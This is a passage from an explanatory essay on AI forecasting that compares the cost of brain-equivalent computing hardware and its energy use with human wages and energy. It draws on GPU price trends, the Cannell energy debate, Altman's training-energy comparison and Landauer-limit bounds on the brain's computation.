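Differences between the forecasters' budgets alone move the date by 14 years, or by 28 if a tenfold gain takes eight years. Three of the four budgets are within a factor of three of each other. Moravec's is far lower, and would make more sense for a machine that could do only a small part of the job, or for a household robot that had to sell in large numbers.

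The 2002 post gave the price of 100 trillion FLOP/s as $39.7 million, about 13 times the crossover price. The poster expected chip manufacturers to close the gap by 2006. Brown, a physicist at Duke University, answered that it was "time to start working on the software", which might take a lot longer. He also thought the hardware figures were too optimistic because they used each processor's theoretical peak speed, and slow memory could reduce actual performance by a factor of four or more. He added that if intelligence depends on many processors working closely together, the network between them would matter more than their speed.

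A machine built two years later suggests that Brown was right about the hardware. Virginia Tech linked 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million, which Moravec called a record low cost, and measured just over 10 trillion operations per second. At that price, 100 trillion operations per second would have cost about $60 million, 50% more than the post's 2002 figure. If prices then fell steadily to $3 per GFLOP/s in 2015, the cost would have reached the $3 million crossover in about 2010.

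### The 2017 calculation

Two years after Grace's article, AI Impacts put ranges into the formula T = log(H/C) / log(R). These are the inputs:

- H, the price-performance that matches a person, ran from 0.4 × 10¹⁰ to 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. The group divided a brain estimate of 10¹⁶ to 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s by $2.6 million.
- C, the price-performance of hardware in 2017, ran from 0.3 × 10⁹ to 30 × 10⁹ FLOP/s per dollar, or $3 down to three cents per GFLOP/s.
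- R, the yearly growth factor, ran from 1.16 to 1.78. At the slower rate a tenfold gain takes about 16 years, and at the faster rate four.

The earliest date combines the smallest brain with the cheapest hardware:

T = log(0.4 × 10¹⁰ / 30 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) ≈ −14 years

The latest combines the largest brain with the most expensive hardware:

T = log(13 × 10¹⁰ / 0.3 × 10⁹) / log(1.16) ≈ 41 years

Human-level hardware therefore arrived, or will arrive, between 2003 and 2058. The slower growth rate gives both dates. If growth is slow, hardware that has already passed the target did so longer ago, and hardware still short of it will take longer to get there.

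Combining only the extreme values exaggerates the spread, so AI Impacts also ran the calculation with a probability distribution for each input. The result ranged from 14 years in the past to 22 years in the future. With a much wider set of brain estimates, it ranged from 31 years in the past to 99 years in the future. AI Impacts weighted the narrower brain estimates at 60% and the wider ones at 40%. It concluded that human-level hardware had a 30% chance of having already arrived, a 45% chance of arriving by 2040, and a 25% chance of arriving later.

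The brain estimate is the weakest input, because AI Impacts converted it from synapse traversals using the ratio found in supercomputers. If Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is used instead, H falls to about 0.04 × 10¹⁰. The date is then about 2019, even assuming the most expensive hardware and the slowest growth.

The hardware price was also uncertain by a factor of a hundred. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, updated 2017) says that graphics processors (GPUs) appeared 10 to 100 times cheaper than two years before. The group did not believe that prices had fallen so far and could not explain all of the difference. The three-cent figure came from manufacturers' figures for theoretical peak performance, which the group thought were up to ten times too high.

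The $2.6 million budget assumes a machine that works day and night. Budgeting for a 40-hour week instead raises H about fourfold, which delays the date by two and a half years at the fastest growth rate and almost ten at the slowest.

### What a brain's worth of FLOP/s costs in 2026

The standard chip for comparison is NVIDIA's H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026) gives a median rent of $3.92 an hour in November 2026 without a long-term commitment. One H100 therefore provides the computing power in Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain for less than four dollars an hour.

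Buying a chip is cheaper than renting one if it stays busy. According to the research group Epoch AI, by the end of 2025 the average dollar spent on AI chips bought about 8.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s at 16 bits. At that rate, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s cost about $11,400, or 43 cents an hour over three years. Like Grace's price, this covers only the chips, while rent also covers the server, electricity, staff, idle time and the owner's profit.

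| Brain estimate (FLOP/s) | Price in 2015 | 2015 trend extended to late 2025 | Average new chip, late 2025 | Rented H100, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | $10 | $0.02 | $0.04 | $0.39 |
| 10¹⁵ | $100 | $0.22 | $0.43 | $3.92 |
| 10¹⁶ | $1,000 | $2.20 | $4.35 | $39 |
| 10¹⁸ | $100,000 | $220 | $435 | $3,920 |

All the recent prices assume the chip runs at its theoretical peak. If slow memory cut performance by Brown's factor of four, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would cost about $16 an hour to rent, and 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would cost about $157 an hour, more than Grace's figure of $100 an hour for a person.

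Rents also vary widely between sellers. On one day in November, Sarı found the H200, a close relative of the H100, listed for as little as $2.09 and as much as $13.78 an hour. Rents don't fall steadily, either. An index from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour for the H100 in the second half of 2023 to $2.80 in March 2026. Sarı's median for November is 40% higher than the March figure, although the two sources collect prices differently. Renting a newer chip saves little. NVIDIA's B200 does a little over twice as much 16-bit arithmetic as an H100 and rents for about twice as much, at $7.99 an hour. At the end of November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reported a sudden surplus of chips, so rents may be falling again.

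### Did prices fall tenfold every four years?

The trend almost held on Grace's figures. The chip price per GFLOP/s fell about 230-fold between 2015 and late 2025, while the forecast implied a 450-fold fall. But AI Impacts' later and much lower prices suggest that $3 per GFLOP/s was already too high in 2015. If the true price was a tenth of that, it fell only 23-fold, and each tenfold fall took almost eight years.

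Studies that follow many chips over time also find slower progress. In 2022 Epoch AI found that GPUs took 8.17 years to deliver ten times as many FLOP/s per dollar, or 6.86 years for those used in machine learning. For chips sold since 2023, Epoch AI finds that FLOP/s per dollar grew 49% a year, with a likely range of 36% to 66%. At 49% a year, a tenfold gain takes just under six years. FLOP/s per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips replaced older ones.

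Moravec's revised 2009 estimate of a tenfold gain every 5 to 7.5 years was therefore closer to the actual pace than AI Impacts' assumption of a tenfold gain every four years. The slowest rate in the 2017 calculation, a tenfold gain every 16 years, was much too slow.

### The contribution of shorter numbers

A FLOP in 2026 often involves less precise numbers than a FLOP in 2015. AI Impacts priced calculations on 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, while AI programs now mostly use 16 bits or fewer. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts only 32-bit performance and notes that modern AI training may run faster than the charted figures because it uses lower precision.

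A single H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits but only 6.7 × 10¹³ at the ordinary 32 bits, a fifteenth as many. Renting enough H100s to match a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s brain therefore costs about $58 an hour at 32 bits, compared with $3.92 at 16 bits. Halving the length of the numbers explains only a factor of two in speed. Most of the rest comes from special circuits that multiply large blocks of short numbers. These circuits are useful for running neural networks, but they would help much less with a program that updates every neuron's voltage separately.

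To compare chips fairly, Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations by the number of bits in each. By this measure, NVIDIA's GB300, which went on sale in 2025, is 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, a tenfold gain every 5.7 years. But the GB300's shortest floating-point numbers have four bits, down from 16 on the P100. If operations are counted regardless of length, the gain is about 150-fold, or tenfold roughly every four years. The pace assumed in 2015 was therefore about right for users willing to use increasingly short numbers.

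Whether 16-bit operations should count depends on the brain estimate. Carlsmith guessed that 8-bit numbers would be precise enough for modelling synapses, so pricing his 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits is fair and perhaps generous. Sandberg and Bostrom's detailed copies track voltages and chemical concentrations through thousands of small updates each second, so 32 bits or more seems safer for them. The H100 is a poor choice for 32-bit work. By Sarı's figures, the RTX 4090 gaming card rents for 48 cents an hour, so the twelve cards needed for 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 32 bits cost about $5.80 an hour, provided the program can be divided among cards with little memory.

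### Which dates were right?

The next table compares the forecasts with the hardware that appeared. It ignores software, as the forecasts themselves did when they dated the hardware.

| Forecast | Date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, late 1970s: 10¹² operations per second in a supercomputer | About 2000 | Met |
| Moravec, mid-1980s: 10¹³ for $10,000 | 2020 or 2030 | Met early, by about 2018 |
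| Post quoted by Brown: 10¹⁴ for $3 million | 2006 | About four years late |
| Grace, with Moravec's brain: 3 × 10¹³ for $100 an hour | 2009 | Met at about that time |
| Grace, with Kurzweil's brain: 10¹⁶ for $100 an hour | 2019 | Met by late 2023 at the latest |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ for $1,000 | 2020s | Nearly met in 2025 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, supercomputer trend: 10¹⁸ for $1 million | 2019 | Missed; cost about $11 million in late 2025 |
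| Grace, with a copy of spiking neurons: 10¹⁸ for $100 an hour | 2027 | Not yet met |

At 2017 prices, the 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in Kurzweil's estimate of the brain cost anywhere from $11 to $1,140 an hour, so the exact date when the machine became cheaper is uncertain. By late 2023, ten H100s supplied that much computing power for $66 an hour, at the rental price in SemiAnalysis's index.

Moravec's $1,000 machine arrived very close to the date he forecast. The average AI chip bought in late 2025 supplied 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for about $1,140, and inflation has roughly halved the value of a dollar since he made the forecast. But that price excludes the rest of the computer, including the 100 terabytes of memory in Moravec's estimate. AI Impacts priced that much disk storage at $3,000 in 2015, and memory fast enough to supply the processor with data at full speed costs far more.

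The 2027 date for 10¹⁸ FLOP/s depends on who is buying. A customer renting H100s would pay 39 times too much. Google designs its own chips and pays only the cost of manufacturing them, so it could get the same number of 8-bit operations from its TPU v6e for about $85 an hour, excluding electricity and everything else the chips need to run. If the average AI chip keeps improving by 49% a year, buyers will be able to get 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for $100 an hour in about 2030. At that rate, the more detailed copies would reach that price in about 2053 and 2070, rather than in 2043 and 2055 as on Grace's trend.

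The result is clearer for AI Impacts' 2017 range for the brain, whose most demanding target was 13 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per dollar. Chips bought at the end of 2025 reached about two-thirds of that, and one more year of improvement at Epoch AI's rate would meet the target. Judged by purchase price and at 16 bits, human-level hardware has therefore arrived for nearly the whole range, well before 2040. The answer is less clear at November's rental prices, because matching the largest brain estimate in the range would still cost about $1,300 an hour.

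### What AI could do on those dates

The early dates forecast for the hardware passed without any machine that could replace a professional. Supercomputers had exceeded 10¹³ operations per second by the early 2000s, but robotics researchers could not use them. In 2004 the company Seegrid was building self-navigating vehicles whose computers ran about a billion operations per second, which Moravec compared to the brainpower of a guppy.

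*Robots are narrowing the gap with humans* (Boyd, 2009) appeared in April 2009, the year of Grace's earliest parity date. It described robots that could peel bananas, steer cars through city traffic and play the violin, and companies were demonstrating a robot receptionist and a robot gardener. Boyd still called matching human intelligence an enormously difficult and perhaps impossible challenge. So either Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was too low, or the right software was missing. The rented gaming cards of 2026 suggest that software was the problem, at least for some work, because a single card can run useful language models on less than three times the FLOP/s that Grace gave for Moravec's estimate.

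The date for Kurzweil's estimate looks better. According to Our World in Data, leading AI systems struggled with basic tasks such as counting until a few years ago, and now they solve complex mathematics problems and write software. Much of the improvement came from giving existing kinds of systems more computing power and data, which supports Moravec's claim that hardware sets the pace of AI. But the match in timing is weak evidence for any particular brain estimate, since estimates between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁷ would all give dates within about a decade of the same advances. Bostrom forecast superhuman AI within the first third of the century, which does not end until 2033.

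The formula also leaves out most of the recent fall in the cost of AI. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Chips become only about 1.5 times more cost-effective a year, according to Epoch AI's trend. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper chips account for between a sixth and a quarter of the fall, and the rest must come from better software, smaller models and lower profit margins.

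Phillips (2026) reported in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that GPU rents rose in 2026 while the price of tokens, the short pieces of text by which AI companies bill their customers, plunged. Phillips attributed the fall in token prices to cheaper open-source models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

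## Does a machine have to match the brain's energy use to be cheaper than a person?

A machine can use far more energy than a brain and still cost less than a person, because energy accounts for very little of what an employer pays for either. Energy matters more when companies want to run a large number of machines, or when a machine has to carry its own power supply.

### The price of a brain's energy

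A brain running on 20 watts uses about 175 kilowatt-hours a year. Industrial customers in Texas, where companies are building many large data centres, pay roughly six to eight cents a kilowatt-hour. At a round ten cents, the price used below unless otherwise stated, the brain's electricity would cost $17.50 a year. The whole body averages 116 watts, or about 1,020 kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $102.

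Energy from food costs much more than electricity. Someone who spends $10 a day on 2,400 kilocalories pays about $3.60 a kilowatt-hour. But an employer pays a wage, which is far larger than the cost of the worker's energy in either form. The table uses the earlier example of the bookkeeper on $30 an hour, now working 2,000 hours a year, with the bookkeeper's energy priced as electricity.

| Energy counted | Cost as electricity | Pay as a multiple of energy cost |
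|---|---|---|
| Brain, one paid hour | 0.2 cents | 15,000 |
| Whole body, one paid hour | 1.2 cents | 2,600 |
| Brain, whole year | $17.50 | 3,400 |
| Whole body, whole year | $102 | 590 |

The gap between the bookkeeper's pay and the cost of the brain's energy reaches four orders of magnitude only if the calculation leaves out the rest of the body and the hours when the bookkeeper isn't working. A higher wage widens the gap, and at $100 an hour, pay is 50,000 times the cost of the energy the brain uses in that hour.

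### The price of a chip's energy

An H100 can draw 700 watts, but a data centre also has to power the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the GPUs' share of the total at about 40%, so each H100 accounts for about 1,750 watts. That much electricity costs 17.5 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Rent is much higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of actual transactions put the H100 at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives late-November prices for the newer B200 and B300. The table applies Epoch AI's 40% to all three chips.

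| Chip | Rated power | Power including overhead | Electricity per hour | Rent per hour | Electricity's share of rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 700 W | 1,750 W | $0.18 | $2.74 | 6% |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2,500 W | $0.25 | $9.52 | 3% |
| B300 | 1,400 W | 3,500 W | $0.35 | $10.85 | 3% |

Electricity is a larger share of the cost for a company that owns its chips. If an H100 and its surrounding equipment cost $40,000 and last five years, the hardware costs 91 cents an hour, and electricity makes up about a sixth of the total.

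### How inefficient could a machine be?

Let W be the hourly wage and p the price of a kilowatt-hour. A brain uses 0.02 kilowatt-hours in an hour. A machine that does the same work on k times the brain's power has a power bill equal to the wage when

k = W / (0.02 × p)

For the bookkeeper, k is 30 / (0.02 × 0.10) = 15,000, so the machine could draw 300 kilowatts. Hosting a server in someone else's data centre costs more per kilowatt-hour, because the price also covers cooling, backup power and security. One customer reported being quoted about 40 cents.

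| Hourly wage | Break-even multiple at 10 cents | Break-even multiple at 40 cents |
|---|---|---|
| $7.25, US federal minimum | 3,600 | 900 |
| $14.25, Massachusetts minimum in 2022 | 7,100 | 1,800 |
| $30 | 15,000 | 3,750 |
| $100 | 50,000 | 12,500 |

These multiples cover only the power bill. A machine that needs more power usually needs more chips, and the chips cost more than the power. At October's price, renting an H100 costs $1.57 for every kilowatt-hour that it and its overhead use. A server built from H100s would therefore cost as much as the bookkeeper when it draws about 19 kilowatts, or 960 times the brain's power. That limit is about one-sixteenth of the limit set by the price of electricity alone.

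### The argument over Cannell's kilowatt

In 2022 the AI engineer Jacob Cannell argued in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is close to the physical limits on energy-efficient computing. He also estimated what hardware brain-sized AI agents would need if researchers knew how to build them. A single 2021 GPU could do enough arithmetic for one agent but had less than a thousandth of the memory required. About 1,000 GPUs together could store the model and run 1,000 copies of it, at about one kilowatt per copy.

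The figure of one kilowatt per copy therefore depends on having work for all 1,000 copies. If a company kept the whole megawatt running for only one agent, the electricity would cost $100 an hour, well above the bookkeeper's wage.

In the comments under the essay, Cannell estimated that power and cooling would cost about $2,000 a year per agent. That implies 23 cents a kilowatt-hour; at ten cents, they would cost less than $900. He estimated that renting the hardware, power included, would cost about $5,000 a year on the cheapest market and $20,000 for business-grade GPUs. At those prices, he saw little or no advantage over low-paid physical labour, but perhaps a tenfold one over programmers and researchers.

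Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that $2,000 a year was trivial for an agent with human-level abilities, and that energy was probably less than a tenth of the cost of computing. He compared energy efficiency to "cheese efficiency", arguing that an AI that consumed a billion kilograms of cheese a second would be impractical, but nobody thinks cheese limits AI. Another commenter, Vaniver, pointed out that birds may fly further per calorie than jets, but airlines care about speed and the number of passengers.

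Cannell accepted that energy was not a tight constraint on the first human-level AI. But he expected it to constrain AI far more capable than people, and to become a larger share of costs as chip progress slowed and chips kept their value for longer. He and Kokotajlo agreed that a machine a billion times less efficient than a brain would be impractical, while one a hundred or a thousand times less efficient might not be. They disagreed mostly about whether to call energy "relevant" under those conditions.

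Cannell also estimated in one comment that a worker costs four or five orders of magnitude more than the worker's energy, and in another that energy is about 0.1% of the worker's cost, a gap of only three orders of magnitude. Both can be right, since the bookkeeper's ratio ranges from 590 to 15,000 depending on what the calculation includes.

Steven Byrnes made the comparison with the minimum wage in a later discussion, where someone had offered a prize for checking Cannell's essay. He wrote that a server using 1,000 times the brain's power would still have an electricity bill well below his local minimum wage. His original figure was 10,000 times, which assumed a 12-watt brain and gave a bill of $12 an hour, against the Massachusetts minimum of $14.25. With a 20-watt brain, the bill came to $20. After a reader questioned the arithmetic, Byrnes lowered the multiple to 1,000, which brought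 the bill down to $2.

The corrected claim holds for electricity, with a sevenfold margin, but it doesn't show that the whole machine would cost less than a minimum-wage worker. At October's rental prices, enough H100s to draw 20 kilowatts would cost about $31 an hour. Cannell's one-kilowatt agent would cost about $1.57 an hour, or $13,700 a year, which is within his own range.

### A billion machines

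The best argument for treating energy as a constraint is based on total energy use. The world generates about 32,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. The table shows how much a billion agents would use if they ran day and night.

| Power per agent | Electricity per year | Share of world generation |
|---|---|---|
| 20 W, as a brain | 175 TWh | 0.5% |
| 1 kW, Cannell's estimate | 8,800 TWh | 27% |
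| 1.75 kW, one H100 with overhead | 15,300 TWh | 48% |
| 20 kW, Byrnes's example | 175,000 TWh | 550% |

Cannell claimed in the essay that the world could support "billions of such agents without dramatically increasing total world power production". This seems wrong for electricity, since three billion one-kilowatt agents would need four-fifths of what power stations now generate. The claim is more plausible if it refers to all energy use, including fuel for vehicles and heating. In the later discussion, Cannell more cautiously estimated that all the world's electricity would run only about 250 million agents at 20 kilowatts each.

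A billion agents running nonstop would work as many hours as 4.4 billion full-time employees. To cover the hours of only one billion employees, agents drawing one kilowatt each would need about 2,000 terawatt-hours a year, or 6% of the world's electricity. That is still more than the largest one-year increase in world generation, about 1,500 terawatt-hours.

Companies are a long way from that scale. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had a power capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, comparable to peak demand in New York State. That could run 30 million of Cannell's agents if the data centres did nothing else. S&P Global puts worldwide growth in AI data centres' power demand at 16% a year. If capacity grew only at that rate, it would reach a billion kilowatts in about 2049.

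More efficient machines would help, but they may not reduce total energy use. S&P Global reports that Google cut the energy per Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year, but says such gains lead people to use much more AI. If Cannell's agents became 33 times more efficient, a billion of them would use under 1% of the world's electricity, but customers might then want more than a billion.

### Is the grid already a limit?

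The answer depends partly on whether the question is about the whole country or a particular site. eWeek's *AI Data Center Power Demand Is Testing the Grid* cites a report backed by the US Department of Energy that put data centres' share of national electricity at 4.4% (176 terawatt-hours) in 2023 and projected 6.7% to 12% (325 to 580 terawatt-hours) by 2028. The country could probably generate that much, but a new data centre needs the power at its own substation. S&P Global finds that projects in some important markets wait six years or more to connect to the grid.

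In *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the think tank CSIS considers electricity the tightest constraint on American computing capacity, ahead of chips and data. Byrnes, by contrast, had expected the world to run out of GPUs long before electricity, because solar cells are easier to make than advanced chips. Cannell agreed that GPU production was then by far the larger bottleneck. Epoch AI also argued in December 2025 that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought.

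Electricity is a small share of the cost of AI, which supports Epoch AI's view. If the price of electricity doubled, the price of renting an H100 would need to rise by only about 6% to cover it. Data-centre companies can therefore afford generators, batteries and remote sites that would ruin a business such as an aluminium smelter. But money can't remove every delay, and a company that has already bought its chips loses a lot while it waits for a power connection.

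Other electricity customers may bear some of the cost. The software developer Simon Willison quotes a Bloomberg analysis that found wholesale electricity prices up to 267% higher than five years earlier in areas near data centres. He also reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all the grid upgrades its data centres need. *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, accepts that the grid is under pressure but denies that data centres will inevitably raise household bills. ITIF wants the government to speed up grid connections for every kind of project instead of restricting data centres.

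Mytton, in *AI data center energy in 2026*, explains why past energy savings may be a poor guide to future savings. Companies used to save a lot of energy by moving their computing from inefficient server rooms to large modern data centres. The leading AI companies already use such data centres, so they can't save energy this way.

None of this makes an individual machine more expensive to run than a person. If one H100 could do the bookkeeper's job, it would stay cheaper until electricity cost more than $15 a kilowatt-hour, about 150 times the price used here. Scarcity could still delay cost parity by letting chip owners charge more than their chips cost to run. Cannell expected that if human-level AI appeared suddenly, demand would push up GPU prices until most of its cost advantage was gone, at least until factories could produce more chips. A power shortage would have a similar effect,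 because companies would compete for the limited number of chips that had electricity.

### Robots and phones

Energy efficiency matters much more away from the grid. Suppose a robot has a two-kilowatt-hour battery and motors that draw 500 watts. Without a computer, the battery would last four hours. A one-kilowatt computer would cut that to 80 minutes, while a 20-watt computer would shorten it by only about ten minutes. The larger computer would also need cooling, and the robot would have to carry the extra weight. Cannell argued that this is partly why robotics lags behind other kinds of AI.

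A human body uses much less energy. It runs a brain and muscles for a whole day on 2.8 kilowatt-hours of food, only 40% more than the robot's battery holds.

Phones have even less power available. A typical phone battery holds about 15 to 20 watt-hours, which would run a brain for less than an hour or an H100 for under two minutes. A phone also has no fan, so it would overheat if it drew more than a few watts for long.

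One solution is to leave the computer in a data centre and connect to it by radio. Phones already do this for chatbots, and a robot could do the same for planning. Relying on a radio link is riskier for keeping balance or catching a falling object, because a lost connection or a delay of a fraction of a second could cause an accident. A robot therefore needs enough computing on board for its fastest reactions, and an efficient chip may be worth a high price there.

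### Brain or body, chip or building?

Comparisons of energy use can also mislead if they count different things on each side. An H100 uses 35 times as much power as a brain. With its share of the data centre included, it uses 15 times as much as a whole body. Both comparisons are reasonable, because a chip depends on its server and cooling as a brain depends on its body. But the chip alone uses only six times as much power as the body, and the chip with its overhead uses 88 times as much as the brain alone. Cannell described his one-kilowatt agent as about 100 times less efficient than a brain but only ten times less efficient than a body.

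When a machine replaces a bookkeeper at work, its electricity adds to the total energy used, because the bookkeeper still eats and still uses 116 watts. Neither ratio is therefore the right one for someone concerned about that total.

### The energy it takes to raise a person

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in New Delhi on 20 February 2026 for counting the energy used in a person's upbringing. "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI’s massive electricity usage*). He mentioned 20 years of food, and then the evolution of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived. He considered it fair to compare the energy a trained model uses to answer a question with the energy a person uses, and thought AI had probably already caught up by that measure (Business Today, 2026). His comparison with human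 development drew criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman’s AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak*.

Altman is right to count the energy a person uses while growing up, but this doesn't help the case for AI much unless many people use each model. Foxxe Labs estimates that a person's body uses 18 megawatt-hours by age 20, including 3.5 for the brain. Training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, and training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 21,600, the amount 1,200 people's bodies use by age 20.

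However, a company trains a model only once and can then run any number of copies, while every person has to grow up separately. The length of a career matters too. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years spreads 18 megawatt-hours over 80,000 hours of work, which adds 225 watt-hours to each hour. If the company retired Llama after a year, the model would have to do the work of about 48,000 full-time employees to bring its training energy per hour of work down to the same level. A popular model could do that, but one built for a small group of specialists probably could not.

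Schooling would add to the human energy total, since classrooms need heating and teachers need food. But anyone who counts schools should also count the factories that make AI chips and the offices where AI researchers work. Figures for a single training run also usually leave out failed experiments and earlier models.

Counting evolution only against people is harder to justify. Byrnes argues that training a model corresponds to a person's learning within a lifetime, and that the genome is more like the program's code. AI also depends on human evolution, because people designed it and wrote most of the text it learns from. If a human bookkeeper's total includes those 100 billion lives, the machine's total should include them too.

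Even if that energy is attributed only to people, each person's share looks modest. Suppose those 100 billion people lived for an average of 30 years and used 100 watts each. Dividing their energy use among the eight billion people alive today gives about 330 megawatt-hours per person, equivalent to 18 childhoods. Llama's training run used 65 times that share, though its energy use can also be divided among its users.

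Altman's comparison of answers is more useful for someone deciding whether to ask a person or a machine, because the energy for training the model and raising the person has already been used. In 2025 he said a ChatGPT query used 0.34 watt-hours, which a brain uses in about a minute and a whole body in 11 seconds. Epoch AI puts a short message to a free chatbot at about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model, which a brain uses in less than two minutes. So Altman is probably right about questions that would take a person several minutes to answer. We can't infer much from this about the effect on the grid, because people may ask a chatbot many questions they would never have put to another person. Altman called concern about AI's electricity use fair, and said the world needed to move quickly to nuclear, wind or solar power.

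Cost parity also depends on who pays. Parents and taxpayers cover most of the cost of raising and educating a worker, and the employer pays only the wage. An AI company has to recover the cost of training from its customers or investors. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity to train Llama would have cost about $2.2 million, or about two cents per hour of work if the model does the work of 48,000 people for a year.

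## How close is the brain to the physical limits of computing?

A machine can undercut a person's wage long before it reaches energy parity. How far it could improve beyond parity depends on how close the brain is to the physical limits of computing. Cannell reasoned in *Brain Efficiency* that if the brain is a million times less efficient than practical hardware could be, machines that match it could still become about a million times more efficient. That improvement might take two decades at past rates, or much less if AI systems did the engineering. If the brain is near the limit, machines will match it only when conventional chips have almost stopped improving.

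One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* doubted that so much depends on the physical limits, and thought the important step was finding algorithms as capable as the brain's. A company that cannot make its machines more efficient can build more of them instead. The limits still constrain how much computing a given power supply could eventually support.

### The cost of erasing a bit

A bit is a 0 or a 1, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Two possible states become one, so the computer's memory becomes less disordered. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the computer has to pass at least as much disorder to its surroundings, as heat. Physicists call the smallest possible amount of heat the Landauer limit, after Rolf Landauer, who derived it in 1961:

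E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature. The brain runs at about 310 kelvin, so for each bit

E = 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules

If the brain spent all of its 20 watts on erasing bits at this price, it could erase

20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits per second

Sandberg's figure of 1.6 × 10²² is more than twice as high because he put the limit at 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

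The Landauer limit applies only when a computer erases information. A computer that adds two numbers and keeps only the sum has erased information, because the original numbers can't be recovered from the sum. If it also keeps one of the numbers, it can run the addition backwards, and the limit sets no minimum energy for that step. Computers that work this way are called reversible. Michael Frank, who researches them, says that practical ones would need such precise engineering that today's best devices would look as crude as "chiseling stone tablets".

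### Carlsmith's limit method

Carlsmith uses the erasure budget to estimate the most FLOP/s that matching the brain could require. An ordinary operation takes two n-bit numbers and produces one, so it erases at least n bits. Real circuits erase many more because they also discard intermediate results. The table divides 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second by the number of bits erased in one 8-bit operation.

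| Assumption | Bits erased per operation | Maximum operations per second on 20 W |
|---|---|---|
| The operation erases only one input | 8 | 9 × 10²⁰ |
| An efficient digital multiplier, at 8n² erasures | 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Each of 3,000 transistors erases one bit | 3,000 | 2 × 10¹⁸ |

The top row is close to the 10²¹ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks is less than 10% likely to fall short of what is required.

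He doesn't think the bound is certain to hold, because the brain may not do anything resembling a FLOP. He explains this by extending his comparison with bridges. Suppose every brick needs a pound of mortar and the builders of an old bridge used 100,000 pounds. If the old bridge is brick, 100,000 bricks are enough for a new one, but if it is steel, the amount of mortar is little help in estimating how many bricks would do the same job. Similarly, a process can erase very little and still take many FLOPs to reproduce. Splitting a number into its two prime factors need not erase any bits, since multiplying the factors gives the number back, but a computer needs many FLOPs to find them.

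Carlsmith's argument therefore also requires that a useful operation in the brain use at least as much energy as erasing one bit, and that one FLOP be enough to reproduce what matters about that operation. The physicist Jess Riedel argued that perception has to discard a lot of information. Trillions of photons may reach the eye from a flying rock, but the brain only needs to decide which way to dodge.

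The evidence from the brain's hardware is stronger. One ATP molecule releases about 27 times as much energy as the Landauer limit, and Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do the equivalent of one FLOP. The brain uses at most about 2 × 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, so if he is right, matching the brain would take at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. Frank partly disagreed because he thought some of the brain's processes might be close to reversible.

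Carlsmith concludes that matching human abilities is very unlikely to require more than 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. He adds that the most persuasive arguments depend on how much energy the brain's parts use and very little on Landauer's principle. In notes published by Open Philanthropy, the physicist Jared Kaplan compared the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. He still found it a helpful answer to people who say that nobody has any idea how much the brain computes. For example, if the bound holds, matching human abilities can't require the 10²⁵ FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for a chemically detailed copy of the brain.

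### Are the brain's ions wasted?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in 2021 that biology is a poor guide to how efficient computers could become. In a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he wrote that a neuron can fire again only after moving thousands of ions back across the membrane in every section of its branches, which makes the brain's computation "something like half a million times less efficient" than the thermodynamic limit. That figure understates the gap if the limit is the minimum energy needed to erase a single bit. Each additional synaptic event uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or four million times that limit, and Levy and Calvert put the gap for a neuron's computation at a factor of 10⁸.

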